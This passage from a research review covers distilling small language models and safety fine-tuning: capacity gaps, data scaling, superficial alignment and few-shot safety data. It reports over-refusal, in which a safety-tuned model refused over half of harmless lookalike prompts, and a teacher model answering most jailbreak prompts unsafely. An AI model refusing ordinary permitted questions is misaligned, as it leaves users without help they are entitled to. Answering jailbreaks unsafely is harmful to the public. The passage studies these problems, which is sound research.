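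| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The result for long reasoning is more certain than the result for teacher size. All five learners with at most 3 billion parameters, including two from the Llama family, did better with short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long reasoning. The differences for teacher size, 0.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.3 points at 3 billion, are no more than noise, because two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others. One more correct answer on the shortest test raises a learner's average by 0.67 points.

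Li and colleagues think that small models cannot absorb long chains of steps. In one of their examples, a small learner trained on long reasoning repeated the same thoughts and failed to stop. To fix this, they mixed one part long reasoning with four parts short. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen learner averaged 45.9% when trained on this mixture, 43.4% when trained on short solutions alone, and 40.3% when trained on long reasoning alone. Training on a similar mixture of solutions from the large and small teachers gave 45.8%.

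Li and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that size is the cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller gap than the general Qwen model of the same size. The two models have about the same capacity, so the difference must come largely from what each had already learned. Li and colleagues suspect that a lack of subject knowledge is a key factor.

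### Comparing learners with their own starting point

Li and colleagues compared their learners only after training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reused their data and code and added each learner's score before training. In most settings, the learner scored worse after training than before. The original comparison therefore mostly shows which teacher lowered the learner's score less. Kajitsuka and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but the possibilities they suggest include forgetting and a mismatch of reasoning style, neither of which requires the network to be too small.

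They also found a flaw in the evidence for mixing. The code used 20 examples per parameter update for mixed data but only two for ordinary training. Learners trained on mixed data therefore received a tenth as many updates, which in itself limits the damage. When they made the number of examples per update equal, the large teacher's solutions alone did as well as the mixture or better. This check used a learner with 7 billion parameters, whereas the reported gains were for learners with 3 billion, so it casts doubt on mixing without refuting it.

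Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which learners had room to improve. They took 15 of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, choosing those on which the teachers' average score was more than 30 points above the learners'. They trained Qwen learners of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and, unlike Li and colleagues, built each teacher's training set from every problem that teacher had solved. They counted a result as a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better small learners but lost this advantage with larger ones.

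With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, training helped on 11 of the 15 tasks, and 8 of those 11 showed a capacity gap. With a short-reasoning and a long-reasoning teacher, training helped on 10 tasks and only 2 showed a gap. In a further experiment with two of Google's Gemma models as teachers, one task out of five showed a gap.

A supporter of the capacity view can fairly cite the results on eight of the eleven tasks, but each result comes from a single training run and about 100 test questions. When the researchers repeated four representative tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap was consistent across the seeds.

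Where the stronger teacher clearly produced better learners, it did so mainly by solving more problems. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the 72-billion-parameter teacher supplied 90 correct examples and the 14-billion-parameter teacher supplied 49. The stronger teacher's learners scored 18.5 points higher on average, but the difference shrank to 3.25 points when the examples were limited to problems both teachers had solved.

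Restricting the comparison to shared problems brings back a small capacity gap. Over all 15 tasks and four learner sizes, learners trained on everything the larger teacher had solved averaged 68.0%, and those trained on everything the smaller teacher had solved averaged 67.5%. On the shared problems alone, the order reversed, to 64.3% for the larger teacher's learners and 65.7% for the smaller teacher's. The larger teacher's solutions to the same problems may therefore have been slightly worse material for small learners. But long reasoning did better than short reasoning on shared problems, 66.1% to 64.9%, so there is no general rule that small learners need simpler reasoning.

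A theory based on size alone would not predict two results on multi-step arithmetic, a task that narrowly missed selection. The half-billion-parameter learner rose from 27% to 89% with the 72-billion-parameter teacher, which shows how much a very small network can represent. With the 14-billion-parameter teacher it reached only 58%. The 7-billion-parameter learner started at 95% and fell to 88% with the 72-billion-parameter teacher.

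### Familiar and unfamiliar answers

A teacher's size and the length of its reasoning are indirect measures of how hard its answers are to learn. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, used a more direct measure, the probability the learner assigns to an answer before training. They collected answers to about 12,000 mathematics problems from two teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B. For each problem, they chose either the answer with the highest probability (familiar) or the one with the lowest (unfamiliar).

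The table gives the accuracy of five learners, in per cent, on 500 test problems from MATH.

| Learner | Familiar, one epoch | Unfamiliar, one epoch | Familiar, five epochs | Unfamiliar, five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 54.6 | 41.8 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| 3B | 66.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 58.6 |
| 4B | 75.2 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| 7B | 78.8 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| 8B | 89.2 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

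The pattern is similar across all ten tests. After one epoch, familiar answers led on eight tests for the 7-billion-parameter learner and nine for the 8-billion-parameter one. After five epochs, unfamiliar answers led on six tests for the 7-billion-parameter learner and nine for the 8-billion-parameter one. Familiar answers still led after five epochs on six tests for the 4-billion-parameter learner, all ten for the 3-billion-parameter learner and nine for the smallest.

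Dang and colleagues also had Gemma score the answers that the trained learners wrote. The 7-billion-parameter learner moved closer to Gemma's way of answering after training on either kind of data. The 1.5-billion-parameter learner moved no closer after training on unfamiliar answers and moved further away after training on familiar ones. Dang and colleagues conclude that the smaller learner lacks the capacity to approach the teacher. In one example, after training on unfamiliar answers, it copied the question and then kept repeating a wrong answer.

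This is the best evidence so far for a limit that depends on the learner, because longer training helped some learners overtake and not others. It still does not isolate the effect of size. The 1.5-billion-parameter learner is a general base model, the 7-billion-parameter one specialises in mathematics, and those with 4 and 8 billion parameters belong to a newer generation of Qwen. The specialised model's advantage could be the same kind that Li and colleagues found between two models of equal size. The scores are also the best from up to 20 saved versions of each learner, which favours whichever kind of data gives more variable results.

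The middle rows of the table suggest that some of these learners had not finished learning. Between the first and fifth epochs, the disadvantage of unfamiliar answers on the MATH problems shrank from 14.2 points to 8.2 for the 3-billion-parameter learner and from 9.2 to 4.4 for the 4-billion-parameter one. A representational limit gives no reason to expect this gradual improvement. Only the smallest learner showed none, with its disadvantage going from 12.8 points to 13.2, so it is the most likely of the five to have reached a true limit.

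### Two theorems about restricted learners

To explain the pattern, Dang and colleagues analyse a much simpler case, in which teacher and learner are both logistic models, like the learner in the two-flag example. The learner trains on the teacher's exact probabilities. If it can take any weights at all, training brings it to

$$\hat{w}=w_0+P_X(w_*-w_0)$$

Here w₀ are the learner's starting weights and w_* are the teacher's weights. The projection P_X keeps only the part of their difference that lies in directions covered by the training inputs.

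Suppose the teacher's score for refusing a request is 3 times the danger of its subject plus 2 times the evidence of bad intent, and the learner starts with both weights at zero. If no training request contains evidence of bad intent, the learner ends with weights of 3 and 0. The second weight stays at zero because the data has no examples of how the teacher responds to such evidence. This is a data limit, and a more varied set of requests would remove it.

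The second theorem covers a low-capacity learner, whose weights must stay within a restricted set F:

$$\hat{w}=w_0+P_{X_F}(w_*-w_0)$$

X_F is the projection of the training directions onto F. A learner can acquire only what is both present in the data and expressible by its class. If the learner cannot detect intent at all, the formula again gives weights of 3 and 0, but this time no choice of requests will change them.

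But the second formula does not hold in general, because its proof treats the teacher's probabilities as if the teacher had also seen only the features the learner can use. Suppose the evidence of intent in every training request equals the danger of the subject. The teacher's score is then 5 times the danger, and the restricted learner matches it by giving danger a weight of 5, but the theorem predicts 3. This learner would be too ready to refuse innocent questions about dangerous subjects.

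The formula is safe if the features the learner cannot use make no difference to the teacher's probabilities on the training inputs. But in that case the learner can match the teacher on all those inputs, so its limited capacity does no harm there. Familiarity, which Dang and colleagues varied in their experiment, does not appear in either theorem. The theorems clarify how data and capacity can combine, but they do not show that capacity caused the experimental results.

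### Adapting the teaching to the learner

Researchers who believe in the capacity gap have developed several remedies that change what the learner learns from without changing its network. Mirzadeh and colleagues have the large model teach a model of intermediate size, which then teaches the small one. The chain can include more than one intermediate model. *MiCoTA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to long reasoning, creating the intermediate teacher by merging models so that it writes reasoning of medium length.

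Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, change teachers during training. They train the learner on problems ordered from easy to hard, using solutions from a smaller, weaker teacher for the easier half and a larger, stronger one for the harder half. On GSM8K, a half-billion-parameter Qwen learner scored 41.4% before training, 44.9% after training with the smaller teacher alone, 44.6% with the larger one alone, and 48.5% with the curriculum.

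The two single-teacher scores differ by less than one standard deviation across three runs, so this experiment showed no clear capacity gap to close, only a failure to benefit from the stronger teacher. The staging does seem to matter. When problems were ranked by the learner's own loss, the curriculum scored 48.2%. Reversing the order of the teachers lowered the score to 45.1%, and reversing the order of the problems lowered it to 45.5%. Cao and colleagues attribute many apparent failures of strong teachers to a mismatch between the teaching and the learner's stage of training.

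The third approach is to retrain the teacher. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained a teacher to copy its learner's probabilities. This helped initially, but the teacher also learned to make the learner's mistakes. On one task the teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and the learner got worse again. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for correct answers, for reasoning to which the learner assigns high probability, and for leaving out steps that add little.

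A half-billion-parameter learner averaged 45.5% on four reasoning tests with this retrained 3-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 39.2% with the original teacher. On two of those tests, Lei and colleagues also tried using an intermediate teacher and removing the hardest examples, and the retrained teacher beat both. The gains on MATH were much smaller, between 0.6 and 2.5 points depending on the distillation method. The retrained teacher's own average accuracy also rose slightly, from 67.9% to 69.4%, so some of the learner's improvement may come from that rather than from a better fit to the learner.

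These successes count against a strict version of the capacity view. If better teaching brings an unchanged learner to a better policy, the learner could represent that policy from the start. The same reasoning applies to the capacity gap. When a weak teacher produces a better learner than a strong one does, the learner can represent the better policy, but training on the strong teacher's answers failed to find it.

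Capacity could still matter indirectly. If the learner cannot represent the strong teacher's policy, training it to imitate that policy may lead it to a bad one. The theory of misspecified learning allows for this, as when log loss selected the coin-flip policy over the better rare-failure policy. On this account, the learner's limits determine which teachers are hard to copy, but a different objective or teacher can avoid much of the harm.

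The remedies also leave most of the gap between learner and teacher. After the staged curriculum, the half-billion-parameter learner solved 48.5% of the GSM8K problems, while its two teachers solved 88.5% and 94.9%. The learner taught by the retrained teacher still scored 24 points below that teacher. A representational limit may account for part of the remaining gap, but so may poorer pretraining or an unsuitable training method. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to compare learners of several sizes with the same pretraining and check whether the small ones can fit even the demonstrations they train on.

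Another approach is to give the learner more computation instead of changing the teacher. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that small learners lack the capacity to absorb a strong teacher's knowledge. The experiment reuses the learner's layers, which adds computation without adding parameters, and tests whether the learner then benefits more from stronger teachers. This tests capacity more directly than changing the teacher would, although extra computation could also make the learner easier to train.

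### The capacity gap in safety training

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, which is often more demanding than safety. A competition problem may need dozens of correct steps in a row, while many refusals need one correct judgement. Gudibande and colleagues found that their learners' text became less toxic with more imitation data, but not more factually accurate. A 13-billion-parameter model seems to have most of the capacity it needs to avoid toxic language, but recognising that a question about cleaning products is dangerous may require much more capacity.

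Shi and colleagues tested for the capacity gap in safety reasoning. They trained their 1.5-billion-parameter learner on reasoning from teachers of different sizes and abilities, and the most powerful teachers did not give the best results. This is why they suspect that overly complex reasoning is hard for a small learner to follow. Teachers that were too weak failed for a different reason. They wrote harmful answers, and training on their output still hurt the learner's results after a filter had removed those answers. A small learner therefore needs a teacher that is competent enough to reason safely, and perhaps one whose reasoning is also simple enough to follow.

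This experiment used only one learner, so it cannot show whether a larger one would have done better with the powerful teachers. Pathmanathan and Huang trained learners of several sizes and found no simple relation between a teacher's size or ability and the safety of its learners; some larger and more capable teachers were worse for particular learners. Small teachers reduced their learners' general usefulness more than larger teachers did. Reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher caused especially large losses in learners of 7 and 14 billion parameters. These learners were several times larger than their teacher, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the losses.

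## The view that the demonstrations are the limit

Researchers who see the demonstrations as the main limit think small learners fall short because they have seen too few demonstrations, because the demonstrations cover too little, or because each one shows too little of how the teacher reached its answer. Poor demonstrations are also the obvious explanation when a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher makes a 14-billion-parameter learner less useful. The best evidence for this view comes from learners of a fixed size that keep improving as developers improve the data.

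### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The learners started from scratch and tried to match the teacher's full output probabilities at every position. One formula fits the results of nearly 700 runs to within about 1%:

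$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

L_S is the learner's log loss per token on new web text, and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of parameters in the learner, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same learner would reach if it trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher, by predicting the real next token. The other symbols are positive constants estimated from the runs.

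Everything after L_T is the learner's shortfall. The teacher enters the formula only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good learners if their losses are equal. Lowering L_T reduces the first term but increases the shortfall, because a better teacher is harder to mimic. The capacity gap appears when the shortfall grows by more than L_T falls. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in learning capacity, by which they mean both the policies a model can represent and how well training can find them. Their law therefore does not separate a representational limit from an optimisation limit.

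It does separate both of these from a shortage of data. The table gives the losses calculated from the fitted constants for a teacher loss of 2.0, roughly what a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher reaches in their setup.

| Training tokens | 1B learner, distilled | 1B learner, ordinary training | 2B learner, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.28 | 2.37 | 2.21 |
| 100 billion | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
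| 500 billion | 2.15 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| Unlimited | 2.09 | 2.08 | 2.03 |

With 20 billion tokens, the distilled 1-billion-parameter learner is 0.28 above its teacher. Unlimited tokens would reduce this gap to 0.09, so about two-thirds of it is due to limited data and the rest to the learner.

More data can also make up for a smaller model, but the more data the model already has, the larger the increase needed. Starting from 20 billion tokens, using five times as many helps the smaller learner about as much as doubling its parameters would. Starting from 100 billion, matching a doubling of parameters takes about 20 times as many tokens, or two trillion, which is well beyond the range Busbridge and colleagues tested.

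Distillation has the largest advantage over ordinary training when data are scarce. In the table, this advantage shrinks from about 0.1 at 20 billion tokens to 0.01 at 500 billion, and with unlimited tokens ordinary training is slightly better. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient only if the learner's training budget is below a threshold that depends on its size, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Someone who would have to train a teacher for a single learner would do better to train the learner directly.

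Safety training usually meets both conditions, since the developer already has the teacher and the demonstrations are few. But the numbers do not apply directly, because the law describes average loss on web text for models trained from scratch, not how often a fine-tuned model gives unsafe answers.

### Reasoning models trained on demonstrations alone

The most striking results supporting this view come from written reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1, and used no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives percentage scores for the Qwen learners and their teacher on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

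| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B learner | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B learner | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14B learner | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B learner | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning, scored 9.3% on the same AIME problems, below even the smallest learner. That learner was trained on R1's reasoning, although Li and colleagues had found long reasoning harmful for models of this size. It had about 100 times as many examples as their models, but it also started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the number of examples may not be the only reason it did well.

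DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations, for more than 10,000 steps. It reached 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. The demonstrations led the learner to a much better policy than its own attempts did.

A supporter of the capacity view can point out that the scores rise with the learner's size even though the data stay the same. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, held the learner's size fixed and changed the data. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set, most with 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen learner, and then scaled the best recipe to 1.2 million examples. The table shows the learner's percentage scores with different amounts of this data.

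| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

On AIME, this 7-billion-parameter learner scored nearly the same as DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter one. In Guha and colleagues' measurements, it beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter learner by an average of 12.4 points over 12 tests. That figure probably overstates the lead, because they measured DeepSeek's learner at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%.

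More data did not help on every test. On 512 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject specialists, the learner scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after training on 1.2 million examples. The demonstrations covered mathematics, programming and science, and evidently lacked the specialist knowledge this exam requires. Someone who thinks the learner's capacity is the limit would also expect this result.

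Experiments on variety also complicate the view. When Guha and colleagues drew programming questions from 16 sources instead of the best two, the average score fell from 41.3% to 36.4% because the additional sources were worse. Variety therefore helped only if quality held up. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting many more questions with one answer each, so different answers to one question could partly replace new questions. However, these tests resemble the training questions, so the results are weak evidence about how many different tasks a learner needs to see.

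The choice of teacher also mattered, and teachers' own test scores predicted poorly how well their learners would do. With mathematics questions, learners averaged 44.2% when the teacher was QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 41.6% when it was R1, although R1 is the stronger model on several of the tests. Learners taught by Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, averaged only 30.6%. The best teacher was intermediate in size, which does not fit a simple rule that learners need teachers close to their own size.

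By 2026 smaller training sets were producing competitive models. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter learner trained on 448,000 examples that led models of similar size on most reasoning tests and beat several larger ones. The paper identifies three faults in ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, of which only the first is purely a shortage of data. The sampled answers cover too little of what the teacher might write, they may not suit what the learner can learn, and the learner trains on the teacher's text but must later continue its own.

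### What changed after 2023

These results look very different from those of Gudibande and colleagues, whose imitation of ChatGPT improved style but left most test scores roughly unchanged. The amount of text does not explain the difference. The 12,000 examples in the second row of the OpenThoughts table average about 11,600 tokens of reasoning, or 139 million tokens in all, and the largest ChatGPT training set had 150 million.

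The starting models were better. The Qwen learner already solved 71% of the MATH-500 problems before Guha and colleagues trained it. But a model did not need a strong start to gain a lot. When they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of their examples, its score rose from 43.2% to 83.8%. The Qwen learner gained less but still scored higher, at 89.0%.

The later projects' demonstrations also matched the tests more closely. Gudibande and colleagues had raised the score on a factual test only by training on examples in that test's style. The later projects did the same on a larger scale, using difficult mathematics, programming and science questions.

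The third change was visible reasoning. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave the learner a finished solution, whereas answers from R1 and QwQ include attempts, checks and corrections. Guha and colleagues tested the value of this by using markers such as "wait" to find and remove self-reflection from their 12,000 examples, which shortened the average reasoning to about 330 tokens. The learner's AIME score fell from 34.0% to 5.0% and its MATH-500 score from 84.0% to 61.8%, both lower than before any training. The experiment shows that the same questions can help or harm a learner depending on what the answers contain, but it does not isolate the effect of self-reflection, because the cut removed almost all of the reasoning.

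*The Distillation Game* (2026) provides similar evidence from newer teachers. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, it scored between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. The benefit was much smaller on the harder MATH problems, where it scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11%. Reasoning from a capable teacher therefore did not guarantee success, and a small learner may need more of it, or an easier version, for harder problems.

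This matters for safety because a refusal on its own is like a final answer with no working shown. If the teacher explains that mixing two cleaning products would release a toxic gas, the demonstration gives the learner both the missing fact and the reason for refusing.

### How much one demonstration conveys

Even without written reasoning, a teacher can reveal more or less about its policy. Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how much revealing more helps the learner in a simple setting with S possible requests, A possible answers and n demonstrations. The learner can represent any policy, so the only limit is data. The error is the total variation distance between learner and teacher, averaged over requests.

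If the learner sees only sampled answers, it has to estimate the teacher's probabilities by counting. For the teacher that begins 60% of its refusals with "Sorry" and 40% with "I", the learner's estimate after 100 samples will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Halving this error takes four times as many samples.

If each sample comes with the teacher's probability for that answer, the learner doesn't need to estimate it by counting. One refusal that opens with "Sorry" gives the 60% exactly. The learner needs to see each answer only once, and it stays uncertain only about the probabilities of answers it has never seen. If the teacher provides its probabilities for all answers, one demonstration is enough to learn them for that request, and errors remain only on requests that never came up.

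The table gives the resulting error rates, with an example of 100 requests and 50 answers. The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner sees | Error | Error with 500,000 demonstrations | Demonstrations for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | √(SA/n) | 0.1 | 50 million |
| Sampled answer and its probability | SA/n | 0.01 | 500,000 |
| Probabilities of all answers | S/n | 0.0002 | 10,000 |

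Zhao and Zhu prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case. The advantage is much smaller when the teacher nearly always gives the same answer to a request, because one sample then reveals almost everything. If the teacher always refuses a request, its probabilities add little information about whether to refuse and mainly help the learner copy the wording. They are more useful on borderline requests, which the teacher only sometimes refuses.

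The learner also has to use the extra information correctly. Matching the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities directly achieves the faster rate without bias. Weighting each sample's log loss by the teacher's probability for it is a natural alternative, but it counts common answers twice, because they already appear more often. The learner then ends up with probabilities proportional to the squares of the teacher's, so the 60–40 split becomes 69–31, however many demonstrations there are.

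This theory treats every request as unrelated to the others, so its numbers would be hopeless for language, where almost every request is new. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral, provides practical evidence for the value of probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning examples made the 3-billion-parameter model brittle and wordy, and it often repeated itself without stopping. Li and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in a small learner and suspected a lack of capacity. Mistral's developers kept the model the same size and trained it on a teacher's output probabilities instead. This reduced the wordiness and made later reinforcement learning more stable, which suggests that at least part of the problem came from the training signal.

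More data cannot make up for information that the demonstrations systematically leave out. Busbridge and colleagues trained some learners only on the token their teacher considered most likely, which hides every alternative. These learners were overconfident about the real next token, and training on more tokens made their confidence less accurate, whereas it made confidence more accurate in learners trained on the teacher's full probabilities. A developer who always records the teacher's most likely answer risks the same effect.

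### When the teacher is wrong

As a learner approaches its teacher, it also picks up the teacher's errors. In DeepSeek's own tests, for example, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts without an external risk control system, and to 4.3% with one. A learner that perfectly imitated R1 without that system would be excellent at mathematics but also very easy to misuse.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed this problem with small mathematical networks. A correct rule t₀ depends on a hidden factor that the teacher t cannot represent, and the learner s trains only on the teacher's outputs. E_ts is the imitation error, half the average squared difference between teacher and learner. E_t₀s is the true error, defined in the same way between the correct rule and the learner, and E_t₀t is the teacher's own error. They satisfy

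$$E_{t_0s}-E_{ts}=E_{t_0t}+\mathbb{E}\left[(t_0-t)(t-s)\right]$$

When imitation is perfect, s equals t and the last term disappears. The learner's true error is then exactly the teacher's error.

Suppose the correct score for refusing a request is 1.0 and the teacher gives 0.6. A learner that moves from 0 to 0.6 gets closer to both the teacher's score and the correct one, and its true error falls from 0.5 to 0.08. But a learner that starts at 0.8 has a true error of only 0.02, and imitating the teacher perfectly raises it to 0.08. More demonstrations can therefore make a learner worse on points where it is already more accurate than its teacher.

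Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the hidden factor raises the true error without changing the course of training or the imitation error. Measuring only how well the learner matches its teacher would therefore not reveal this increase. In their simulations, enlarging the learner hardly changed the gap between the two errors. Their model is deliberately simple, and its learner learns only from the teacher. A language model also has knowledge from pretraining, so it may recognise a danger that its teacher missed, unless fine-tuning removes this ability.

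Supporters of the data view can accept this analysis, since a teacher's blind spot is a fault in the demonstrations and better demonstrations would correct it. They can also argue that only consistent errors do lasting harm. Hara and Hino cite earlier models in which the teacher's errors are random and a learner can come closer to the correct rule than its teacher does. Guha and colleagues' results fit this argument, because removing answers that failed various checks brought no significant improvement in their main experiments. But Shi and colleagues saw harm from weak teachers even after filtering, which counts against the argument.

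Finding a consistent error requires a standard that does not come from the teacher, such as test requests that independent experts have judged. If the learner matches its teacher closely but fails this test, Hara and Hino recommend improving the teacher before enlarging the learner. If it cannot match the teacher at all, they suspect it lacks capacity, although too few demonstrations or poor training could produce the same result.

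## The view that the safe policy is already within the learner

Pretraining exposes a language model to many refusals, safety warnings and reports of crimes, so it can probably continue "I can't help with that, because" sensibly before any safety training. Researchers who hold this view conclude that fine-tuning teaches such a model little about what is dangerous or how to decline, and that the demonstrations mainly show it which of its existing behaviours to use.

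If this view is right, neither capacity nor the number of demonstrations limits much of safety training. The learner can represent the safe policy, because it already behaves that way in some circumstances, and it needs few examples to choose among a few candidates. Suppose it has two candidate policies that differ only on harmful requests, which one answers and the other refuses. If half of all requests are harmful, the squared Hellinger distance between the policies is 1, and the earlier bound for a teacher within the policy class shows that 11 demonstrations identify the right one with 99% probability. With a million candidates, 37 demonstrations would be enough if every wrong candidate were at least that far from the teacher.

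Real fine-tuning adjusts billions of parameters rather than picking a policy from a list, so the view depends on whether pretraining has narrowed the choice to something like a short list.

### LIMA and what became of its hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known statement of this idea. They hypothesized that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, while later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, mostly from community websites, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, crowdworkers rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases. The crowdworkers also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model trained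 on 52,000 examples.

Gudibande and colleagues later showed that style easily sways such raters, so these results are weak evidence about knowledge. The safety results are more modest. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples involved a toxic or malicious request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It failed more often when the malice was implicit, which suggests that the 13 examples taught it to refuse but not to recognise every request it should refuse.

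Critics objected that a model with all the necessary abilities should reach its best score after very little training, whereas scores on many tasks keep rising with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds that results from small datasets and prompts show only that superficial methods work to some degree. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer by making the required score part of the definition:

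$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here θ is the pretrained model, T a task and δ the required score. P is any program that can use the model, whether it adds a prompt, fine-tunes on stored examples or inserts new parameters. C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one that uses the model.

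Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score to 72.2%. The gain clearly depended on pretraining, because the best score from a 7-billion-parameter network with random weights was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

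The critics were partly right, however. A 3-billion-parameter model reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, or 16 bits for every parameter. Shorter programs may exist, since no method can be sure of finding the shortest. Even 4,358 bits can distinguish 2^4,358 policies. If these were all as distinct as the two in the opening example, the same bound would require about 6,000 demonstrations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the length of the final program, not the data and computation used to find it. None of their tasks concerned safety, though *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a safety version of the hypothesis, in which safety gains come from small shifts in the directions along which a model makes decisions.

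### A few hundred refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how safety changes with the number of safety demonstrations. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon, training only small matrices added to the models. The training data combined 20,000 general instructions with 100 to 2,000 harmful requests and safe answers, mostly refusals, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

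With no safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Only 100 examples made its answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. Scores on three tests of general ability barely changed.

With 2,000 examples, though, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as questions about killing weeds. The training set had taught it to refuse but contained too little to teach it when not to. Training on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" also reduced harmful answers less than training on the same requests phrased as instructions. A few hundred examples can therefore select a behaviour without teaching the learner when to use it.

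Over-refusal is still a problem. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested four reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. Their reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it turned harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too. The paper links both patterns to over-refusal, because the models rarely consider a dangerous possibility and then decide against it.

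### A thousand reasoned examples

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for small datasets in reasoning models. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one with a relevant safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o then scored the answers for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers kept 1,000 of these, balanced across types of harm and sources.

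They fine-tuned five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers on four tests totaling 1,033 harmful prompts, and the average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. The last column gives the percentage of safe answers for a version of the same source model that had received ordinary safety training.

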